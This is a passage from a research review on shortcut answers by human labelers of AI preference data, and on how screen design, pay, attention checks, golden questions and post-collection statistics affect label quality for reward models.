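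Shi and colleagues tested this on 160 people, each of whom judged five pairs with the new screen and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's data 66.3% of the time with the new screen and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers left out the people most certain of their answers. Judging a pair took 18 seconds longer on average with the new screen, and some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than from the claims.

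This is the most direct test of a redesign on AI outputs, but it used only ten different pairs, so one wrong label in Anthropic's data would affect a tenth of the results. The researchers also removed pairs that required specialist knowledge and pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words, so the study can't show whether the screen helps people judge answers that are hard to check, or whether it discourages them from choosing by length. Shi and colleagues say the screen doesn't suit judgments of tone or coherence, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the text as a whole.

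### Splitting the judgment

If one summary of an article leaves out a main point and another gets a name wrong, labelers may notice both faults immediately and still disagree about which is worse. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, when they trained an OpenAI model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four summaries. For Reddit posts, two labelers made the same choice 46% of the time and two of the researchers did so 61% of the time, while random picking would produce 25% agreement.

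Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe or correct a problem in a summary instead of choosing the best summary. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both are real. This could help even more with the proofs. Finding the false step may take an hour, but once someone has pointed it out, another person can check it in a few minutes.

The suggestion is untested, and a study of a different task points to a weakness. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) had people check labels presented as the work of an AI. They were less likely to correct a label when reporting an error also required them to supply the right value. Labelers who have to describe any problem they report have a similar reason to say there isn't one. The answers also don't rank two outputs that each have a problem, unless the developer decides how serious each problem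 is.

The change also would not have fixed the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues suspected in their own data. Their models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers think some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick to check and copied summaries are usually accurate. A copied summary contains few errors to report, but a separate question about whether it covers the main points would have been harder to answer just by checking for copying.

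Some developers now ask such questions before the overall choice. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), people score each answer on criteria such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people highlight passages they like or dislike and give reasons before choosing. These projects show that the format is practical, but not that it produces better choices.

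Separate scores let people give every item the same rating, a shortcut that a forced choice rules out. Separating the questions can also change the answers in ways that are hard to interpret. In another of Beck's experiments, on hate speech, people labelled statements differently depending on whether the questions were on one screen or two. If the developer combines the scores with a formula, the formula replaces people's own view of how much each criterion matters. Keeping the overall choice at the end preserves that view, but people still have to make the difficult trade-off.

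### Ties and "can't tell"

If the screen offers only two buttons, a labeler who hasn't worked out which output is better has to guess. A third button could let them give no answer instead, which does less damage than a guess. Suppose 100 people compare the two proofs, whose true gap is 4, and 40 of them don't read closely enough to judge.

| What the 40 do | How the developer treats it | Share for the correct proof | Gap the reward model infers |
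|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Counts the guesses | 79% | 1.3 |
| Press "can't tell" | Counts half a vote for each proof | 79% | 1.3 |
| Press "can't tell" | Leaves the answer out | 98% | 4 |

Counting "can't tell" as a tie is therefore as harmful as guessing. But leaving out every tie would also be a mistake, because someone who has read two goldfish poems and found them equally good has given useful information. A better screen might have separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell". Labeling scales often merge the two, as Meta's lowest grade did. The instructions for the project on highlighted passages discourage ties almost entirely, so some labelers have to guess.

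As with "no opinion" in surveys, people who would have made the comparison may press the button instead. The button can still be worth offering even if many people press it. On a pair with a gap of 0, 100 forced answers with a 40% lapse rate carry 9 units of information. If the 40 people who would have guessed press the button, the other 60 answers carry 15 units. The button yields less information than the forced choice only if more than 64 of the 100 people press it.

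That calculation depends on people knowing when they are guessing. Someone who picks the longer answer after a quick look may believe they have judged the comparison properly and never press the button. The people who do press it may also differ from the rest. The remaining labels should improve if labelers without medical training skip the medical questions, but they could get worse if modest labelers skip them and overconfident ones don't.

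### Asking how much better

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" have a less obvious benefit, which is that they make easy pairs more informative. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model grades as follows:

1. The labeler gets an impression of the value gap, which is the true gap plus random error.
2. Cut points divide the possible impressions into grades. With cut points at −3, 0 and 3, an impression of 2 becomes "A is slightly better" and an impression of 3.5 becomes "A is much better".
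3. Fitting the reward model estimates the cut points from the labels along with the scores, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much more "much better" means than "slightly better".

With a single cut point at 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next table gives the Fisher information per label with and without grades, using the made-up cut points above.

| Value gap | Choice only | Choice with two grades on each side |
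|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.20 |

Without grades, a label on a pair with a gap of 4 gives about a fourteenth as much information as a label on a tie. Grades raise this to almost three quarters, because the split between "slightly" and "much" better shows how large the gap is. This makes pairs with a clear winner worth asking about, so a developer who collects grades has less need to ask about near-ties. Grades don't help with the proofs if labelers don't read them.

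The gain depends on people using the grades in roughly the same way. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on new data, but that is an easy test if most grades lie near the middle of the scale. A labeler can also click "slightly better" every time, and the model would then infer a series of small gaps.

### Rating one output at a time

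A labeler could rate each long output separately, which means holding only one in mind at a time. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of their project but dropped them. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model's outputs changed. Labelers could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy when most scores were 7 or 8.

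*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared the two formats directly. In a graduate computer science course, 33 people judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two people judging each pair. They rated the answers one by one from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of preferring neither.

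| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two people reach the same verdict on a pair | 54% | 59% |
| Same, corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Agreement on the score or the size of the difference (kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that comparisons are no more reliable than ratings, contrary to what developers usually assume. But they measured agreement and had no independent standard of quality to check accuracy against. They also didn't record which format was better for long or difficult answers.

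The same person's verdicts on the same pair matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. The pairs that divided people in one format had only a 25% overlap with those that divided them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this to mean that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. If they are right, developers can't expect a list of hard pairs to still apply after they redesign the question. But with only two labels per pair, some disagreements are accidental, so the overlap would be low even if the same pairs were hard in both formats. Chance alone would produce an overlap of very roughly one in eight.

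### Pairing outputs that differ more

Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good. A developer can widen the gap in quality by taking the answers from different models, as Feng and colleagues did for their easy set. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, consider comparisons between answers to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this because it needs only a score for each answer.

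Comparing answers to different prompts could widen the gaps in quality. As a made-up example, suppose that answers to the same prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that average quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 because the model is better at some tasks than others. The typical gap between two answers is then 1.4 for the same prompt and 3.2 for different prompts.

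Sun and colleagues argue that pairs of answers to different prompts can train a better reward model, and they tested this with simulated labels at six levels of noise. Human labelers, unlike simulated ones, would have to read two prompts and decide what it means for a goldfish poem to be better than an answer about the president of South Africa. They might choose the more interesting question instead of the better answer. Part of the information is also wasted, because the reward model will mostly have to rank answers to the same prompt. Until someone tests these pairs on people, using different models to answer the same prompt seems safer.

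### Saying what "better" means

Some comparisons are hard because the question doesn't specify a standard, and rewording it takes almost no effort. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of paths on a map. A vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. One path might have the higher score so far while the other followed the best route to the goal. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to decide for themselves whether to judge by the score or the route.

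Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced this with questions that pointed to one standard or the other. People's answers moved towards the intended standard, but the shift was statistically significant for only some standards and settings. The experiment didn't involve text. For the proofs, a developer could ask "Which proof is correct?" instead of "Which is better?", so that labelers know the clarity of the writing doesn't count. The narrower question doesn't collect opinions about the writing.

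A standard that is hard to apply can make the task worse. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge paths by the quality of the decisions and then moved them to a new game, where the training had no detectable effect. People who had learned to add up points used that standard in the new game. The researchers suspect that the harder standard tired people out, and those who had learned it reported more trouble staying focused.

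### Letting an AI check the outputs first

An AI model could look for the false step in the proof and show the labeler what it found. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labeling by how often they matched labels that people had verified. People without AI tools matched 81% of the labels on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones, while AI labeling guided by people matched 87% and 77%. The larger gain on objective tasks fits the idea that AI is most useful for checking facts. But if AI tools also helped produce the verified labels, any mistakes those labels share with the AI labeling would count as agreement.

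Labelers may accept the AI's advice uncritically, which would be a new directional shortcut. In Beck's experiment with labels attributed to an AI, people who were more sceptical of AI judged the labels more accurately. This is an association, and participants weren't comparing AI outputs, but it suggests that trust in the AI led some people to miss errors.

Deferring to an AI can make individual labels more accurate but majority votes less accurate. Suppose again that 30% of labelers find the false step in a pair of proofs and the rest guess. An AI then tells the labelers in a note which proof is flawed, and it is right for 80% of pairs. The careful 30% still rely on their own reading, and everyone else follows the note.

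| Labels per pair | Majority correct without the note | Majority correct with the note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 86% |
| 3 | 72% | 84% |
| 9 | 83% | 82% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80% |

Errors from guessing tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but labelers who follow the same wrong note all make the same mistake. Developers rarely collect as many as nine labels per pair, so guessing errors have less chance to cancel out and the note looks like a clear improvement. However, if the AI that writes the notes consistently misses one kind of error, people's labels will largely repeat the AI's judgment, and the reward model will learn to miss that error too.

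An AI-written note that points to a passage without naming a winner may be safer, since the labeler can check the passage instead of trusting the AI's judgment. Developers could also ask labelers for a first choice before showing the note, or leave the note out for a random share of pairs. Comparing the labels made with and without the note would then show how much it influences people, and including some deliberately wrong notes would show how often people repeat the AI's mistakes.

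## Which ways of managing labelers reduce shortcut answers?

A developer can also keep the question the same and change who answers it and under what conditions. In satisficing theory, shortcuts depend on motivation and ability as well as difficulty, so it should help to make labelers care more about the answer or to give hard questions to people who find them easier.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue for borrowing such methods from survey research. They point out that labeling is much like a web survey, except that labelers answer the same kind of question repeatedly and often continue until they choose to stop. They suggest reminding labelers who click too quickly, or who keep choosing the same option, that the task matters. They also discuss hidden test questions, and say they had not seen labeling projects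 use the kind that tells people which answer to pick.

Researchers have since tried that kind of question on labelers, and Beck's experiments tested whether people trust labels suggested by an AI, another of the paper's concerns. The slides for a 2026 course, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, report experiments on screen design, the order of items and AI suggestions, but none on reminders. The evidence on motivation comes almost entirely from surveys.

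### Warnings, promises and reminders

Survey researchers often measure attention with an instructional manipulation check, which looks like an ordinary question but includes an instruction to ignore the question and select a particular option. Anyone who answers the question itself hasn't read the text properly.

Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, randomly assigned 1,168 people to see one of four messages or no message before an online survey with two such checks.

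| Message | Passed the first check | Passed the second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| "We check answers for care" | 66% | 79% |
| The same, with a reminder that answers are anonymous | 63% | 77% |
| A request to promise to read carefully | 46% | 76% |
| An offer to show how the person's opinions compare with the nation's | 39% | 69% |

The first two messages worked best on the first check, but they also told people to expect simple questions testing whether they were reading the instructions, so some people may just have been looking out for those questions. The plain warning also made people spend longer on the survey and skip fewer questions. The promise had no detectable effect on either.

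Clifford and Jerit also compared some answers with official voting records. Without any message, the correlation between education and saying one was registered to vote was 0.12, close to the true figure of 0.15. With the messages, it rose to between 0.25 and 0.36. Some messages seem to have made well-educated people more likely to falsely claim they were registered, and less educated people more accurate. The groups were small, but the result shows that people can pay more attention and still give more biased answers. A labeler who feels watched might similarly choose whichever output looks more responsible, such as the one with more warnings.

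In *Can We Turn Shirkers into Workers?*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2016) ran three studies testing whether three kinds of inducement could make inattentive survey respondents pay attention. More people passed the attention checks, but their other answers were no less noisy, and some people quit the survey.

Reminders during the survey also had mixed results. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) showed people a message when they answered faster than 350 milliseconds per word of the question, too fast for most people to have read it. In six experiments, this reduced rushed answers by roughly 10–24% among people who rushed at least once. One reminder worked about as well as several, and very few people quit.

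In one experiment, Conrad and colleagues used seven simple arithmetic questions, so they could check whether slower answers were also more accurate. Overall, they weren't, as 22.6% of people got at least six right with reminders and 22.0% did without. The researchers also asked a random half of participants to promise at the start to answer carefully. The next table breaks down the share who got at least six right.

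| Education | No reminders | Reminders | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| College degree | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 38.8% |

Only two of these six differences are statistically significant. The gain from reminders among people with some college (p = 0.04) could easily be chance, given six comparisons. The gain from the promise among graduates (p < 0.001) is much less likely to be chance and is the best evidence here that an appeal to motivation can improve answers. Conrad and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps most when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the person. If so, a promise won't help a labeler who can't follow the proofs at all.

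A minimum time per word also suits short questions better than long outputs. At 350 milliseconds per word, the minimum for two ten-page proofs with 500 words a page would be 58 minutes. A mathematician who found the false step in 20 minutes would get a reminder to slow down, but someone who left the proofs open for an hour without reading them would not.

The least encouraging result comes from people who, like many labelers, had already passed quality checks. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) studied more than 1,000 people who had told a large American survey that they supported both raising and cutting police spending. A random group saw their two answers again and had to say whether they had meant both. Nearly half said no. Yet the group didn't slow down afterwards, and 33% of them contradicted themselves on abortion a few pages later, compared with 35% of those who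 hadn't been shown their answers. Blatte and Schaffner suggest that people attentive enough to pass the first checks may be harder to improve.

None of these experiments tested requiring labelers to give reasons for their choices, as some labeling projects do. Writing a reason could force a labeler to compare the outputs, but Wu's study showed that people will write sensible reasons even for choices they never made. Extra work can also change people's answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe how survey respondents learn to say "no" when "yes" leads to more questions. A developer who asks for reasons should therefore ask for them with every answer, including "can't tell".

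### What attention checks measure

Attention checks may be more useful for finding careless people than for making them more careful. Li (2022) compared survey answers with administrative records and found that people who failed attention checks gave less accurate answers. However, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023) warn in *Comparing types of attentiveness measures* that checks may annoy people and so reduce their motivation.

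Passing a check is also weak evidence of effort on a hard query. In *Attentive Turkers*, Hauser and Schwarz (2016) predicted that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, would do better on checks than university students because such workers learn from experience. The workers did do better. But reading instructions carefully takes a few seconds, and someone who always does it may still skim a proof.

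The polling company YouGov concluded from its own work on these checks that attention also changes during a session. This fits Blatte and Schaffner's data, in which about 2% of people contradicted themselves on both policing and abortion and another 7–8% on only one. Measurement error could produce the same pattern, but a developer who sorts labelers into careful and careless people will probably miss many shortcut answers.

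### Paying for effort that the developer cannot see

Economists use principal–agent models for situations in which one party pays another whose effort it can't observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies one to preference labels. In this model, a labeler judges a query carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random, so 1 − η is the lapse rate. The labeler dislikes effort and risk, and chooses η after learning how the pay works. The developer wants a high η but sees only the labels.

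One way to estimate η is to have an expert label some of the same queries. The chance that the two agree is

agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

where c is close to 1 if careful people nearly always choose the same output and close to 0 if they are split. The next table applies this to labelers and experts who follow the Bradley–Terry model when they are careful. The last column gives the number of checks a developer would need to pass a fully careful labeler 80% of the time, while passing one with a 20% lapse rate only 5% of the time.

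| Value gap | Agreement, no lapses | Agreement, 20% lapses | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.0% | 52.4% | about 43,000 |
| 1.5 | 70.2% | 66.1% | about 830 |
| 4 | 96.5% | 87.2% | about 58 |

So the near-ties that can be most informative for training a reward model are almost useless for checking the labeler. On three real datasets with many close pairs, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test would need 100–500 checks per labeler. If a labeler does 1,000 pairs a week, the developer may gain little by having an expert check the work instead of paying the expert to do the labeling.

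One proposal is to show labelers some queries twice and measure how often they repeat their choice. This needs no expert and allows for differences in taste. It works well if careful people rarely change their minds. But in a small study that repeated judgments after three days, people often didn't prefer the same answer again, partly because they could call a tie. It therefore seems optimistic to treat inconsistency as mostly a lack of effort.

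A repeat test also rewards directional shortcuts. A labeler who always picks the longer output will make the same choice both times and earn full pay, even if the developer swaps the order of the outputs.

The model also compares two ways of paying labelers: a fixed bonus for passing a test, and pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Suppose the bonus goes to labelers who seem careful at least 80% of the time. With few checks, a labeler has to aim well above 80% to avoid failing by bad luck. With thousands, a labeler who is careful 82% of the time will nearly always pass, and any further effort earns nothing.

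Because labelers adjust in this way, extra checks help less than they would in an ordinary statistical test. The developer's loss from not seeing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its former size with a bonus, and to 25% with rising pay. These are mathematical results about an idealised labeler, and the paper didn't test either scheme on people.

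The most important assumption for hard queries is that η is the same for every query, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe as a simplification. A labeler with a 5% lapse rate on jokes and a 40% lapse rate on proofs would get a single score in between, and could raise it as much by taking more care with the jokes as with the proofs.

### Golden questions reward care on easy queries

Golden questions are questions with known answers that developers hide among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a similar model to work out what makes a good golden question. Its answer should be certain, because a labeler who disagrees on a close pair may just have different tastes. It should also look like the ordinary questions, so that labelers can't try hard only on the golden ones.

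To find such questions, they score all the pairs with a reward model and take those for which its predictions are most certain. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets tested.

They then tested these questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Some people's tasks included golden questions, and others' included pairs with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". In each group, they compared people who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining queries was larger with golden questions, so golden questions were better at identifying careful labelers.

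Liu, Cai and colleagues also write that golden questions seem to have a stronger influence on behaviour, but this comparison can't show that. Careful people do better on both golden and ordinary questions, even if the golden ones don't affect how they work. To test for an influence, researchers would have to compare people's average accuracy with and without golden questions, or with and without a bonus for getting them right.

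The two requirements also conflict when a developer uses active query selection. The selection algorithm picks the pairs that the reward model ranks as least certain, while the method for choosing golden questions picks those it ranks as most certain. A golden question with an obviously better output will stand out in a batch of close pairs. A labeler who doesn't notice the test can still pass it with little effort, because most golden questions can be answered at a glance.

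The labeler in the earlier example, who lapses on 5% of easy queries and 40% of hard ones, would be right about 96% of the time on easy golden questions with a gap of 4, compared with 98% for someone who never lapses. The developer would probably pay the bonus and never learn about the lapses on hard queries such as proofs.

Golden questions can be hard. A developer who plants a false step in a correct proof knows which version is right, but the labeler still has to find the mistake. Developers could use such questions to reward care where it is most needed. This method works only for outputs that can be right or wrong, and labelers might learn to recognise the kinds of mistakes that developers plant.

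Paying labelers per item makes the problem worse. Suppose labelers earn $2 per label, and a pair of proofs takes 20 minutes to compare carefully or one minute to skim. A careful labeler makes $6 an hour and a skimmer makes $120. If labelers value their time at $30 an hour, the extra 19 minutes cost them $9.50 per pair. A bonus for golden questions could make up for this, but if only one pair in ten is golden and guessing is right half the time, the bonus would have to be about $190 per correct golden answer.

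Paying by the hour, or paying more for queries that take longer, removes the penalty for being careful. But it doesn't reward care, since a labeler earns the same for leaving the proofs open on the screen without reading them. Hourly pay with a modest bonus for catching planted errors would be a sensible combination to test on people.

### Giving hard queries to experts

Experts should take fewer shortcuts because the same query requires less work from them. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that domain experts, such as doctors and lawyers, provide high-quality labels, but that these labels are scarce and expensive. They recommend that all labelers pass a set of golden questions before starting, and that developers monitor agreement during the work. Their slides give no figures for how much any of these measures improves labels.

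Two studies give reason not to expect too much from expert labelers. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to favour longer documents, and two of the graders in *GTBench* agreed only moderately. Neither study had untrained people judge the same outputs, so the experts may still have done much better than other labelers would have.

Whether an expert is worth the price depends on how well ordinary labelers would do for the same money. Suppose an expert costs as much as five ordinary labelers and gets 90% of hard pairs right. If the ordinary labelers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 84% of the time, so the expert is the better choice. If they are each right 76% of the time, the majority vote will be right slightly more often than the expert. These estimates for the majority vote don't hold if the ordinary labelers share a shortcut,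 such as choosing by length.

### Session length and the mix of queries

Fatigue seems to increase shortcuts. In one experiment, Conrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer the same seven questions near the start of a survey or after about 60 others. People rushed more when the questions came late, though reminders reduced rushing about as much then as they did early on. This supports shorter sessions, but the experiment measured speed, not accuracy, and the survey was a single session of about 20 minutes. Labeling may differ because people also get better with practice.

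Some evidence suggests that labelers' answers also change during a task. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an experiment in which people were less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive when the tweets appeared later. The design couldn't show whether people were tired, had become used to offensive language or had learned to apply the definition better.

They also point out that active selection chooses queries for their value to the model, without regard to their effect on the person answering. A session made up only of informative queries may contain only hard ones. Showing queries in random order would spread the effects of fatigue evenly, but they note that this can't be done when an algorithm chooses each query in turn. A partial solution is to let the algorithm choose a whole batch and then shuffle it, perhaps with some easier queries added.

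Easy queries use up part of the labeling budget, so they help only if they reduce shortcuts enough to make up for the information lost. Suppose labelers have a 40% lapse rate on close pairs, each of which gives 0.09 units of information. Replacing one pair in four with an easy one that gives almost no information is worthwhile only if the lapse rate on the remaining close pairs falls to about 31% or lower. It doesn't have to fall as far if easy pairs take less time or also serve as golden questions. None of the studies described here measured whether mixing in easy pairs lowers the lapse rate on close ones.

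*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tests a recommender system that ranks the available labelers by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and sends each query to someone near the top. Labelers made fewer errors than under a system that ignored mood and fatigue. The trained model's accuracy also improved, though by a smaller margin.

The labelers in this study were simulated, however, and the tasks were classifications, such as recognising handwritten digits. Mortágua based the simulation on research about mood and alertness over the day, and assumed that fatigue worsens performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. The results show that a developer who knows how fatigue affects people can use that knowledge. Measuring how much fatigue affects preference labels, and whether it affects hard comparisons more, would require real labelers. A developer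 could, for example, hide pairs of proofs with planted errors at random points in sessions of different lengths.

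## Can shortcut answers be detected and corrected after collection?

Once labels are collected, a developer can only work with what the dataset records, which is usually very little. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*, large-scale training typically uses each comparison only once. A single label can't show how often people would choose each output, and most datasets don't record how long the labeler took or how much they read.

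A developer can pay for a second label to measure agreement, but agreement can be higher when the labels are less accurate. Suppose two people label the same pairs independently. Every pair has a gap of 0.5, and the longer output is better in half of them.

| How both people label | Each picks the better output | They agree |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully every time | 62% | 53% |
| Guessing on 40% of pairs | 57% | 51% |
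| Picking the longer output on 40% of pairs | 57% | 59% |
| Always picking the longer output | 50% | 100% |

A developer who kept the labelers with the highest agreement would keep the worst ones. Hamby and Taylor found something similar in surveys, where people who took more shortcuts looked more consistent. The problem is greatest on close pairs. At a wider gap of 1.5, careful people agree more often, on 70% of pairs compared with 65% for people who pick the longer output 40% of the time.

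### Close pairs and hidden differences

Even unlimited labels may not show why people are split. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, extends the Bradley–Terry model with two terms:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × value gap

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The default is any tendency to choose A that has nothing to do with its value, such as a preference for longer answers. Attention is 1 for a careful labeler and 0 for one who learns nothing from the outputs.

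When labelers have no default answer, an even split can mean that the two outputs are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The split depends only on the product of attention and the quality gap. Two goldfish poems with a gap of 0.5 and full attention produce a 62–38 split, and so do two proofs with a gap of 4 and attention of 0.125. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the 62% but doesn't distinguish the two cases.

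Uneven attention can also put outputs in the wrong order. Random lapses can't reverse the majority preference on a single pair, but a reward model combines many pairs. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. A's advantage is hard to see, while B's advantage over C is obvious. Labelers compare each pair 100 times.

| Pair | Wins for the better output if everyone is careful | Actual wins for the better output |
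|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73 | 55 |
| A and C | 88 | 55 |
| B and C | 73 | 73 |

The majority is right every time. But A has 110 total wins and B has 118. When every pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by total wins, so the reward model puts B above A. Xing uses a similar example to prove that this kind of reversal is possible.

This error makes the comparisons inconsistent with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's small lead over B and B's large lead over C imply that A should beat C 77% of the time, not 55%. Xing found larger inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

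A shortcut that all labelers share may be undetectable from the labels alone. For example, if length adds a fixed bonus to an output's score in every comparison, the labels still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the reward model learns the bonus as if it were quality.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated queries show whether people disagree with each other or with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in the opposite order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers to check that people noticed they were identical. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently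 than preference, but the study shows that these checks are easy to include.

The next table shows how often different labelers would choose the same output twice if they didn't remember their first answer.

| Labeler | Same order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, gap of 4 | 96% | 96% |
| Careful, gap of 0.5 | 53% | 53% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first output | 100% | 0% |
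| Always picks the longer output | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the order of the outputs exposes people who choose by position. But when two outputs are close in quality, a careful labeler's answers look almost the same as guesses. To detect people who choose by length, a developer has to change which output is longer, as in the study of lawyers.

The direction of conflicting answers helps distinguish position bias from random error. Suppose 100 people judge a pair in both orders and 30 of them contradict themselves. If 15 chose whichever output was shown first and 15 chose whichever was shown second, the errors look random. If 27 chose whichever was shown first, position is the likely cause. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) applied this measure to AI judges comparing texts that people had already rated, and found that position bias occurred mostly on close pairs. If people behave the same way,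 a developer who repeats only easy queries will miss most of the position bias.

### What time can and cannot show

A fast answer may mean that the query was easy or that the labeler didn't think about it. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded effort in more detail by blurring the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Each of 300 people judged ten pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so each of the 1,000 pairs received three labels.

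People reread something in 54% of cases, most often the answer they went on to choose. Labels agreed more often when people reread an answer and less often when they took longer to read. Longer reading times probably reflect harder pairs, so a developer who threw out the fastest labels could lose many good ones. People also tended to skip the later parts of answers, where a proof could easily contain a false step.

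De Langis and colleagues point out that reading only a few of the words is also ambiguous, since it can mean carelessness or an easy choice, such as when the first lines show that one answer is useless. Their study left out the longest tenth of texts, where skimming is probably most tempting, and its unusual screen may have changed how people read.

Other researchers use response time to measure how strong a preference is, on the theory that people decide faster when they like one option much more. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times to choices clearly improved learning in experiments with preferences between images. People can take in an image at a glance, so most of the response time may go into deciding, whereas with text much of it goes into reading.

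Kaufmann and colleagues tested response time on text, using MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers with four human labels each. Their method, ResponseRank, works in three steps:

1. Put comparisons that should be similar in other respects into groups, for instance all those by the same labeler on texts of similar length.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group by a sign of how strong the preference was, such as a short response time.
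3. Train the reward model to predict the recorded choices and to give larger gaps to comparisons with higher ranks.

Every version was trained on one randomly picked choice out of the four for each pair. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

| Information about strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random ranks | 47.7% |
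| Response time | 47.2% |
| Labeler's own grade ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four labelers | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than random ranks. It had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.05 with agreement. The recorded time also included answering extra questions about each pair, which Kaufmann and colleagues suspect hid any useful signal.

The gain from labelers' own grades was too small to distinguish from chance. Using agreement raised the score by 3 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four labels per pair, so labeling 70% of the pairs this way takes 2.8 times as many labels as labeling every pair once. The method is therefore attractive mainly when those labels already exist. Also, if all four labelers took the same shortcut, the method would treat their agreement as a large gap in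 quality. The higher score on a separate test suggests that agreement in MultiPref mostly reflected quality, though some of it could still come from shortcuts.

### Estimating how often people lapse

Besides taking a majority vote, which helps only with independent errors, a developer can estimate how careful each person is and correct for it.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do this for people who compare two answers during an ordinary chat. The answers come from two different language models, A and B, and A is usually better. The chance that a user picks A's answer is

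1/2 + attentiveness × (share of careful people who prefer A − 1/2)

If careful people prefer A 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, or a lapse rate of 50%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, uses this to estimate each user's attentiveness, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The developer then trains only on labels from attentive users.

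A user's choices alone can't establish how attentive they were. Cai and Li note that a user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if careful people also prefer A 60% of the time, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2, if careful people always prefer A. They suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to estimate how often A is better. That may be too few, because if experts choose A in 70% of 50 examples, the margin of error is about 13 points, and the same user's attentiveness could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

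The method assumes that careless users choose at random and that each person is equally careful on every query. It can fail when a shortcut favors one side. If A's answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a user who always picks the longer answer will choose A more often than careful people do, and will look fully attentive.

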